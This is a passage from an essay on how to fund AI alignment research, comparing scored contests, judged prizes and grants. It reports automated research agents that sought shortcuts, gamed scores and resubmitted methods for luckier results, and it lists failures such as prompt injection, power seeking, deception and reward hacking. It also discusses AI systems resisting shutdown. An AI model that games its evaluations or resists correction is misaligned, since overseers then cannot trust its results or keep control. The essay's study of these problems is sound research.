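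They tested this on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model's labels are the only guide for training a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W},$$

where $W$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $S$ is the accuracy of the strong student it trained, and $C$ is what the student achieves when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 per cent, the student 75 and the correctly taught student 80, the score is 0.75.

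Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on a production model, the gain was only half a point, which could have been noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts, such as when they noticed that the most common answer to a question in a set of maths problems was often the right one.

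Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request disguised by an attacker |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions slipped into the data it is processing |
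| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
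| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Each agent then trained a small model for about half an hour, got a score, shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

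The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

They then took the geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

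The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. In every case the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all conversations staged by Petri, a tool that tries to provoke it. However, when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This is a reason for contest organisers to use several benchmarks and keep one hidden.

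Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for the people.

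The agents' lead over people is smaller than it first appears. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six human proposals averaged 20 per cent, but this compares the winner of a long search with an average proposal. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one. People also had to submit ideas untested, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the luckiest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better.

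They also admit that their benchmarks only approximate how a model would misbehave in use, that some methods may have damaged abilities they didn't measure, and that they didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. An earlier title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader than the paper's title, which mentions only well-characterised failures.

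Most of the agents' findings were incremental. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods built on one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues told agents to accept only ideas that an AI judge considered novel, the winning methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So agents can cheaply produce the small, checkable improvements that critics associate with scored prizes. A sponsor who pays people a large prize for similar improvements may be wasting money.

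### Problems that agents cannot score

Automation could also widen the gap between problems that have scores and problems that don't. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts can disagree about whether an answer is good. They think alignment involves more fuzzy tasks than research on making AI more capable does. A developer can measure how well a model writes code, but can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it turns against people. Researchers have to measure something else and judge what the result implies about that danger.

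One such judgement is how to combine evidence. Suppose a developer has three tests, each of which passes a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. All three will pass it once in 1,000 times if their mistakes are independent, but could pass it as often as once in ten if they share a blind spot. A developer who wrongly assumes independence could therefore underestimate the chance of this a hundredfold, even while reporting every result accurately. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse when agents do the research, because agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. They also worry that agents trained to win human approval will mostly make errors that reviewers don't notice.

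Agents could therefore produce benchmark results much faster than people can interpret them. Chen and colleagues accept part of this. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Others may appear only after a model has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow.

Wen and colleagues think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help agents work on problems that have no score, and the Alignment Research Center hopes that researchers can move towards answers to a theoretical problem by improving their score on a metric. But Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to become designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them. If they are right, prizes like SafeBench, which pay for new benchmarks, will become more useful than prizes for the top score on an existing one.

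It is also unclear what people would do with the time that agents save them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a strong bonus for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. A researcher who hands one benchmark to an agent might move on to the next benchmark unless somebody pays for work that is harder to score.

### Leaving theory to grants

Defenders of scored prizes can answer that grants should pay for the vaguer work, so prizes can stay narrow. UK AISI's Alignment Project, for example, gave its 60 grants to researchers in fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics. Among them, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working with colleagues to apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of advanced AI, which seems hard to score on a leaderboard.

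Some of the money came from the AI developer OpenAI, which gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company says it did so partly because today's dominant methods may not scale as expected. It wanted people outside the leading companies to explore conceptual and "blue-sky" ideas that would still matter if those methods fell short.

At the same exchange rate, the project's £27 million is about $36 million, roughly 100 times the combined prize money of the backdoor puzzle and Gray Swan's October contest. Scored prizes that small are unlikely to divert much of the field's money from theory. An alignment contest with tens of millions of dollars in prizes, like the one Rethink Priorities considered, would compete with grants much more evenly.

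The grants may not last, though. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. The institute has since written on its page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A theorist whose problem will take five years can't plan around a single round of funding.

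## The case for paying for ideas by expert judgement, and how such prizes have fared

A prize could also reward theoretical work if experts judged the entries. People who favour judged prizes argue that the scoring, not the reward, draws researchers to easy problems. A sponsor can ask for a better statement of a problem, or a proof that a popular approach can't work, and let experts choose the winners. Sponsors have tried this in AI safety since 2017, and five programmes have together paid out more than $600,000.

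### Why experts might do better than a score

Entrants can't tune their work to unwritten rules. In a discussion of one early contest, a participant advised organisers to write only the rules needed for basic logistics and leave the rest vague, so that people would have less to exploit. Experts can also recognise a trick, such as a model that scores well by refusing every request.

Judges can reward partial progress too. They could pay Alice, the newcomer in Wentworth's story, a few thousand dollars for a clear account of why her approach to Eliciting Latent Knowledge failed, which might save the next person from repeating it.

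In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a panel of experts gives the sponsor a rough measure of conceptual work, such as $y = t_2 + \eta$, where $t_2$ is the effort spent on it and $\eta$ is the judges' error. A bonus for $y$ encourages conceptual work, which a benchmark bonus would displace. But experts probably make larger errors than a computer marking a benchmark, and in the model the best bonus is smaller when the measure is noisier.

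Retroactive prizes also let the judge see finished work instead of a plan, and researchers don't have to write an application. *Announcing the corrigibility research fund* gives both reasons, and adds that prizes can sometimes buy more research per dollar than grants, because many people will think about a problem in the hope of winning. The fund also hopes that public awards will draw attention to good ideas.

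Expert judgement takes a lot of time, though. If an expert spent two hours on each of the 197 proposals in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest, the reading would take almost ten weeks of full-time work. Experts who can judge such proposals could often be working on the problem instead. Entrants who want to please the judges can study the judges' published opinions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the judges chose fairly, especially in a small field where judges and entrants know each other.

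A retroactive prize also depends on researchers trusting that the money will still be there. Suppose a researcher thinks a fund has a 50 per cent chance of still paying prizes next year and that, if it does, a good paper would have a 20 per cent chance of winning $20,000. The expected prize is $2,000, which would not pay for many weeks of work.

### The AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019

The AI Alignment Prize rewarded recent work on alignment in general instead of setting a particular problem. The first round ran in November and December 2017. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano declared the prize a success. They had received over 40 entries, far more than they had hoped, and paid out $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000.

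Interest didn't last. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, gives these figures for the four rounds. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Round | Entries | Winners | Paid | Winners as a share of entries | Money paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | 15% | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | 14% | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | 17% | $833 |
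| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | 40% | $2,000 |

The wiki lists the total as $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000. The organisers' announcement confirms the amount for the first round, so the mistake is in either the total or one of the later rounds.

Entrants couldn't have known these odds in advance. Still, the money per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three-quarters, so it seems unlikely that the prizes were simply too small. Looking back on the decline, the organisers said that the prize lacked prestige and that running it took too much of their time.

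Some readers had lost interest because they thought the money went to people who would have done the same work anyway. One objected to an award for a 67-page paper that was already under way when the contest began. Another had stopped thinking about the prize because the winners mostly seemed to be people of a certain standing. A third looked through 16 awards and found no winner who had a full-time job outside alignment and no other support for the work.

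One of the winners replied that he had been busy with coursework and research on designing molecules. He had developed his idea, a way to limit an AI's side effects, in his spare time, working perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months. He had also used it in an application to a research centre and in a statistics project, so he had other reasons to work on it. A reader's criticism of his first winning essay prompted his next one. He spent about 13 hours solving the problem and writing it up.

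Another entrant gave better evidence that a judged prize can draw out conceptual work. He usually didn't like to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but an essay describing his research agenda seemed suitable for this contest. He thought he would probably have written it much later or not at all without the prize.

One of the prize's funders defended rewarding work that would have happened anyway. He wanted good alignment research to attract money reliably, and refusing to pay for work already under way would leave the money with him instead of a researcher. It would also put pressure on winners to pretend that they had needed the prize. Another participant thought that critics expected results too soon. If a few people do most of the best research, they will win the early rounds, and others will make the effort only once they believe the prizes will continue. He suggested that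 this might take more than a year, and that organisers should commit in advance to keep paying.

In both arguments, the prize is a way to change the field over several years. But while it ran, the AI Alignment Prize mostly recognised existing researchers and projects. One participant concluded that the money would do more good as small, steady payments to beginners, who can't afford to gamble on winning a contest.

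### Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022

Christiano also leads the Alignment Research Center. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Rob Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the center's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods completely fail. For its 2022 contest, the center asked for answers to a single problem.

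The problem is easiest to see in Wentworth's factory, where an AI can alter what the cameras show. Suppose the developers add a component that answers questions such as "Did anyone get hurt today?", and train it on days when people know the answer. The component might learn to report what the AI knows, or it might learn to report what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both kinds of component are right on every day that people can check, so the training cannot favour the honest one. Their answers differ only when the cameras are misleading, which is when the developers most need the truth.

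Entrants proposed training strategies meant to produce honest answers, and the center's researchers looked for counterexamples, plausible cases in which a strategy would still fail. For example, someone might propose penalising slow answers, because reporting what you know should take less work than predicting what somebody else would think. But the AI might represent the factory in concepts so unlike ours that translating them takes longer than predicting a person's answer. The penalty would then favour the dishonest component.

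This kind of judging depends less on taste. An expert who rejects a proposal has to describe a case in which it fails, and the entrant can dispute the case or repair the proposal. Researchers can also use the method to criticise plans for AI systems that nobody has built, which no current benchmark can test. Experts still have to use judgement to decide which cases are plausible.

By mid-January 2022 the Alignment Research Center had received 30 proposals from 25 people. It paid $70,000 to eight of them, including $20,000 to Sam Marks, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Holden Karnofsky would have won another $15,000, but the center ruled him ineligible because he sat on its board. Some of the best proposals came from a board member, which shows how small the pool of experts was.

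The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in its contest. It had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal, but the 32 prizes it awarded ranged from $5,000 to $20,000. It also gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, which brought the total to $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal received.

Unlike the AI Alignment Prize, this contest clearly drew new work, because entrants had to answer a specific question the center had only recently posed. The center also planned to publish summaries of the proposals and the counterexamples. That would reduce the secrecy Delaney worries about, since later researchers could see which ideas had failed and why.

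An entry that changed the center's research is harder to find. Later in 2022 the center published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, a problem that had become central to its approach. This work on heuristic estimators led to the matrix completion prizes and the White-Box contest. A LessWrong moderator who recommended the paper guessed that people had spent hundreds of hours on the earlier contest, but didn't know of any new proposal that the judges had found especially promising. The contest may still have helped the center rule out ideas, but the center seems to have found its next direction itself.

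The contest may also have helped with recruitment. The center was hiring in early 2022 and told applicants that its report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge was the clearest introduction to the problems it worked on. Anyone who wrote a strong proposal had already done much of the preparation for a job there.

### AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023

Later that year AI Alignment Awards opened two contests with prizes of up to $100,000, paid for by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. The first was about goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For instance, an agent trained on video game levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to run right, and will then run past a coin in the middle. The second was about the shutdown problem, which is how to build a powerful AI that lets people turn it off.

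Entrants didn't need to solve either problem. They could define it more rigorously, find a new obstacle, or suggest a way of detecting the failure. The organisers wanted to find people who might become good alignment researchers, and said that newcomers were their main audience. They asked for only 500 words at first. Akash, one of the organisers, explained that this let people get feedback on an idea before they spent time formalising it or running experiments, and that judges would often ask for a longer version of a promising entry.

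The panel included Soares and Wentworth, so if expert judges can draw people towards the hardest problems, this contest had a good chance of doing it.

It also drew complaints about its legitimacy. A machine learning researcher skimmed the four judges' publication records and found one first-author paper at a top conference among them. He thought colleagues would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find a single senior researcher willing to take its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman agreed that large prizes, subjective criteria and a panel from a small community would together look suspicious to established researchers, even if the judging was fair. He thought the Inverse Scaling Prize, another contest he was helping with, reduced the problem by using a larger panel and partly measurable criteria.

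A researcher who had published mathematical work on corrigibility objected to the judges' views. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the belief that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered what would happen to less radical proposals. He thought the technical side of corrigibility was mostly solved, while the organisers considered it one of the most important open problems in alignment. A sponsor who wants expert judgement therefore has to choose among experts who disagree about how much of the problem is left to solve.

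The organisers said they would have preferred precise, measurable criteria, but they thought researchers had not yet defined many of the core problems well enough to write such criteria.

The contests drew 118 entries. According to the winners' announcement by AI Alignment Awards, the judges gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, which add up to $61,000, and a few honourable mentions of $1,000. The judges evidently found no entry exceptional enough for the larger prizes the organisers had reserved.

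Elliott Thornley won the largest prize for work on the shutdown problem. He proved two theorems showing, roughly, that under certain conditions a more useful agent will face more situations in which it tries either to prevent its own shutdown or to cause it. A safe design therefore has to break one of the conditions. Thornley suggested dropping completeness, the assumption that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone torn between two careers may still be torn if one offers $100 more a year, which would mean they were never exactly indifferent. Thornley proposed training agents to be torn in this way between being shut down earlier and later, so that they would have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

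Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a short impossibility proof. Suppose an AI has four options, with these made-up payoffs.

| Option | Chance of shutdown | Payoff if shut down | Payoff if not shut down | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

We might want the AI to follow two rules. First, when two options carry the same chance of shutdown, it should choose the one with the higher expected payoff, so it prefers A to B and C to D. Second, it should not give up anything to change its chance of being shut down. If one option has a higher payoff than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the AI should choose that option, so it prefers B to C and D to A. Together, the rules make it prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so whichever option it picks, it would rather have another.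 Snyder showed that similar cases exist for any non-trivial set of goals, so every solution to the shutdown problem has to break at least one of the rules.

Soares expected the result to be useful for analysing other people's proposals. It is the kind of conceptual progress that defenders of judged prizes hope for, and it is also demonstrable, since a reader can check the cycle in a few minutes. A sponsor could hardly have written a scoring rule for it without already knowing roughly the answer.

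The judges were less impressed by some other winners. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a mathematical framework describing how a system in training picks up goals that merely correlate with the intended one. Wentworth didn't think the proposal was particularly promising, and noted that Ruthenis recognised this, but praised his unusually strong grasp of the problem. That grasp is a good reason to encourage a researcher, and doing so fits the organisers' aim of finding talent. Paul de Font-Reaulx won $5,000 for an entry about the structure of human values. Wentworth found the idea interesting and new to him, but saw little technical development in the entry.

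The three largest prizes went to entries with theorems or a mathematical framework. Experts who are free to reward any idea may still favour formal work, partly because it is easier to compare and defend. In this contest, that preference doesn't seem to have led them to reward incremental results.

Ethan Perez and three colleagues won $6,000 for an existing paper on using language models to write tests of other language models, which produced 154 datasets. The money went to the other three because Perez had advised the project. The panel included two sharp critics of easily measured research, but it still gave a prize to a paper that makes models easier to measure.

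The organisers would have to follow entrants' careers to learn how well the contests worked as recruitment. Other sponsors have pursued that aim more directly. In 2026 Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 for short essays on questions such as what a foundation with hundreds of billions of dollars should do about AI. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, he says he wants to find a research collaborator and tells people not to worry if they lack expertise. A sponsor like this can benefit from a weak essay if it leads to a good hire.

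### Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, 2023

Some sponsors want ideas that would change their own minds. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that challenged its basic assumptions about AI. After FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid. People who had started work for the contest had relied on the sponsor's promise to pay, a risk that researchers who have already received their grants don't face.

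Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller version, seeking new considerations that could affect its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely that was to end in catastrophe. Open Philanthropy (2023) hoped the prizes would encourage people to publish work they had begun for the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy (2022) had already announced that it would accept work posted since 23 September 2022, months before the contest formally opened, so that nobody would hold back good research while waiting. This was sensible, but it means we can't infer from the number of entries how much work the contest induced.

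It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totalling $225,000. One of the $50,000 prizes went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn that Soares fears. The other went to three researchers who argued that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Other winners argued that deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals, has less than a 1 per cent chance of arising by default, and that AI systems that learn by imitating people are probably safe.

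So entrants could win by arguing that Open Philanthropy, which was worried about AI, was too worried. They may still have been writing to suit the judges' tastes, because Open Philanthropy had asked to be challenged. But a sponsor can at least reward people for disagreeing with it.

The judges didn't endorse every conclusion, and they sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for something they thought was false. Open Philanthropy (2023) also said that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. Luck therefore mattered more than it would in a contest with a fixed scoring rule, even if the judges chose well.

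When Open Philanthropy named the winners, it didn't report that any of them had changed its mind. It gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which people had debated and estimated the risk of human extinction, and called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The institute had finished the tournament in October 2022, before the contest opened, and Open Philanthropy had not paid for it. A retroactive award was the natural way to recognise the work, but the contest did not prompt it.

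### The Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026

An AI system is corrigible if people can correct it, change its goals or shut it down without it resisting. Max Harms, the alignment researcher who manages the Corrigibility Research Fund, also wants the AI to try to keep people in charge, for instance by pointing out its own flaws, so an AI that obeys only because it has no choice would not meet his standard.

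Some of this is easier to test than the rest. *Agents Gone ROGUE*, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives agents ordinary computer tasks in which finishing the task conflicts with staying open to correction or shutdown. It measures how the agents behave, while Harms mainly wants to know what an agent is trying to do.

The fund planned to spend at least $200,000 in 2026, about half of it on retroactive prizes for work done that year. Over the summer Harms awarded the first $27,000 to six researchers, partly to learn how the process worked. He scheduled another $40,000 for the end of September and at least $60,000 for mid-December, which is still to come. The same work can win more than once. Harms intends to reward work from earlier years too if the fund continues into 2027, which he can't guarantee. The size of the September and December awards was public in advance, so the fund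 could encourage new work as well as reward finished work, though six months gives a theorist little time to produce something new.

Theory and experiments can both win, and entrants may disagree with Harms about what corrigibility is. One reader argued that public work on the subject is harmful, because a perfectly obedient AI could help a few people seize power. Harms replied that he might pay for a good argument to that effect, and that he had already set aside money for a critic. But his announcement favours work that people building real systems can use. He warns that theory is unlikely to get funding if it is too esoteric to interest someone like the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as is any work incompatible with mainstream machine learning.

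Harms makes the awards alone, subject to final approval by Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that houses the fund. He is a volunteer and had never made grants before. He refuses to give money to himself, his family or anyone at his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This rule protects him from accusations of favouritism, but it probably excludes some of the people who have thought about corrigibility longest.

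He has described in detail how he chose among more than 100 grant applications, so the fund's grants are better evidence of his judgement than its prizes are. He knows that publishing his opinions gives applicants something to imitate, and he became suspicious of applicants who cited his work without seeming to understand it. He also worries about a "streetlamp effect" in his own choices. An applicant's record is often better evidence than the application, but relying on it sends money to people who are already well known.

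As a check, Harms had Anthropic's Claude assess 93 of the applications separately. After reading its assessments and thinking further, he changed his mind about roughly one in eight, most of which he had liked at first. Claude often gave credit for code that ran as described, whereas Harms was worried that applicants might only pretend to care about corrigibility. An automated judge might bring back the preference for work that is easy to check.

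A retroactive judge also has to notice good work. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to make almost any goal corrigible without making the AI perform worse. Harms admits in *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026) that he missed the paper when it came out in 2025. He now calls it very impressive and has given Hudson's new research group a $20,000 grant. If an expert who runs a fund for this one subject can miss such a paper, judges who cover more subjects will probably miss more.

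Harms gave eight grants totalling $132,000, many of them to people new to AI safety. He accepts that some may not produce much, because he sees bringing outsiders into the field as one of the fund's main purposes. But a podcast interview, rather than the money, first attracted two of the grantees. Harms told Wiblin in the October 2025 interview that almost nobody had tested his version of corrigibility in practice. Both grantees got in touch after hearing him, and one was already writing a thesis on the subject. The grants may still let them spend more time on it.

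The applications also suggest that scoring may not be the only cause of the pull towards demonstrable work. There was no benchmark, and an expert who wanted conceptual research was choosing the winners. Yet many applicants proposed to show that current language models sometimes resist correction, which Harms considered easy and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work or a mathematical definition of corrigibility, although he thought both were promising.

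Applicants may have learned these habits in machine learning or taken his warning about esoteric theory seriously. Either way, removing the score was not enough to change what most of them offered. Ben Saudek, an undergraduate in mathematics and philosophy, had spent the summer writing essays on the theory of corrigibility that Harms found useful, but he applied for money to train a language model. Harms was surprised, and gave him $3,000, hoping he would also keep working on the theory.

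## Experiments on whether rewards change what researchers attempt

Harms's applicants might have offered the same demonstrable work under any payment rule. Testing whether the rule matters requires giving similar people different rules and recording what they try. Economists have run such experiments, mostly to learn how companies should pay for innovation, and have looked for similar patterns among biologists and designers. Some of their results support the worry that prizes make people cautious, and others contradict it.

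### Paying for late success

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a worker who has two periods in which to succeed or fail. In each period the worker can use a conventional method, try a new one, or shirk. The conventional method succeeds with a known probability $p_1$. Nobody knows the new method's probability, $p_2$. It looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the conventional method:

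$$E[p_2] < p_1 < E[p_2 \mid \text{success}].$$

A worker who explores tries the new method first, keeps it if it succeeds, and goes back to the conventional one if it fails. Over both periods, exploring produces at least as many successes on average if

$$E[p_2] \geq p_1 - \frac{p_1\left(E[p_2 \mid \text{success}] - p_1\right)}{1 + E[p_2 \mid \text{success}] - p_1}.$$

It can be worth accepting a lower chance of success in the first period to learn about a new method. Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and one success would raise our estimate for the new method to 80 per cent. With two periods, trying the new method first is worthwhile if its initial chance of success is at least 38.5 per cent. Someone who cared only about the first period would want at least 50 per cent. If there are more periods in which to use what they learn, or colleagues who can copy a discovery, it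 is worth trying even less promising methods.

Ordinary performance pay discourages workers from exploring because it punishes early failure, which is likely when someone explores. Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success. Under such a contract, someone who succeeds and then fails earns less than someone who fails and then succeeds, and can even earn less than someone who fails twice. The employer also has to commit to the contract in advance and give workers prompt feedback.

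Like this contract, a prize with a single deadline pays nothing for early results, so an entrant who spends the first three months on a failed idea loses no prize money and can still win. But the entrant has to pay rent during those months. If the organiser gave a weekly bonus to whoever led the leaderboard, entrants would have a reason to avoid ideas that might fail at first.

### The lemonade stand

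Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory at Harvard Business School's computer laboratory. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, the price, and the drink's colour, sugar and lemon content. There were more than six million combinations.

In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district, and mentioned that he had never tried another location. His strategy worked reasonably well, but the best one was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade by the school. A participant who moved there had to change several other things before earning as much as under the old strategy. Participants could therefore adjust the manager's strategy or risk some periods of low profit while looking for a better one.

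Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to payment rules. The table compares the three main groups. Amounts are in "francs", each worth one US cent.

| Payment | Participants | Ended at the school | Early choices outside the business district | Average profit in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs a period | 51 | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 40% | 51% | 111 |
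| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | 47 | 80% | 82% | 140 |

"Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?" (Ederer and Manso, 2013) reports an experiment in which participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, starting with a previous manager's recipe and location. Participants who earned a share of profits from the start mostly made small changes to that recipe. Those who earned a share of profits only in the last ten periods used the first ten to explore, and were twice as likely to end up selling at the school, the most profitable location.

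Risk aversion explains part of the difference. Participants who were paid a share of all profits could have recovered the cost of exploring from later profits, but the more risk-averse among them were less likely to find the best strategy and made less profit.

Ederer and Manso also told some participants with the delayed-reward contract that they would have to stop after ten periods if their profits were too low, which they could avoid by sticking with the old recipe. Only 45 per cent of them ended at the school, compared with 65 per cent when the experimenters promised a payment to anyone they stopped early.

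This is direct evidence that a payment rule can change which approach people choose, and it partly supports the critics of scored prizes. Steady pay for measured results led to the least exploration. Holmstrom and Milgrom's flat wage may have done better than that, although the difference in how many people reached the school could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The delayed reward clearly did better than the flat wage. People on the flat wage explored less systematically, and only 55 per cent kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 per cent of those with the delayed reward. The flat wage's disadvantage may be smaller in alignment, where many salaried researchers care about the problem, than it was in the experiment.

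The experiment resembles a safety contest only loosely. Sessions lasted about an hour, participants earned $24 on average, and they had no rivals. They could find the best strategy by trial and error, which may not work for a conceptual problem. The experimenters also wanted participants to increase profit itself, so nobody could do well by exploiting a bad measure.

Since Manso wrote the theory and helped test it, an independent replication would be especially useful. Huang (2025) and two colleagues registered one, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* They planned to recruit at least 379 people in China, the same number as in all the original experiments combined, and at least 144 in the United States. In March 2026 they still listed the study as ongoing.

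### Biologists on long and short grants

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, looked for the same effect among working scientists, but studied grants rather than prizes. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit, supports biomedical researchers for five years at a time, often renews the support, and encourages them to take risks. The comparison scientists held R01 grants, according to MIT News, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The NIH used shorter review cycles, set deliverables in advance, and was less forgiving of failure at renewal.

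The sample included 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed from 1993 to 1995, and the researchers followed their work through 2006, according to the university's article, reprinted on the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009). Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to comparison scientists with similar earlier records, then compared how each group's output changed. If the Howard Hughes scientists went from two major papers each to five, while similar scientists went from two to three, the programme's estimated effect would be two extra papers per scientist.

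The Howard Hughes scientists published high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggested they were exploring new subjects. Azoulay said funders should reward "future performance, not performance today".

This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute may have picked scientists for promise that didn't appear in their earlier records, and some of them might have improved without its funding. The two funders also differed in several ways, so we can't tell how much the five-year term mattered compared with the freedom from fixed deliverables.

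Still, the study involved real research over many years, so it is the closest of these comparisons to long-horizon work on alignment. It also complicates the choice between prizes and grants, because a theorist with a one-year grant and a list of promised papers may feel much of the same pressure to choose low-risk projects as a contest entrant. Defenders of scored prizes suggest leaving conceptual problems to grants, which will work better if the grants are long and the grant-makers don't mind failed attempts.

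### One prize or ten

Unlike these comparisons, the field experiment in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) involved a contest, which a large biotechnology company hosted with high-profile judges. The researchers randomly assigned entrants to two equal-sized groups. One group competed for a single prize, and the other for the same total amount divided among the ten best entries, with larger prizes for higher places.

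The single prize produced significantly more novel projects without reducing average output, and teams that competed for it produced more than teams that could share the money. NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* (2020) attributes the novelty to greater risk-taking.

Someone might take more risks for a single prize. Suppose a sponsor has $100,000, and an entrant can choose between a safe project that will certainly come fifth and a bold one that has a 15 per cent chance of coming first and otherwise wins nothing. The sponsor could offer ten prizes, falling in steps of $2,000 from $19,000 to $1,000.

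| Project | Expected winnings with ten prizes | Expected winnings with one prize |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, always fifth | $11,000 | $0 |
| Bold, 15% chance of first | $2,850 | $15,000 |

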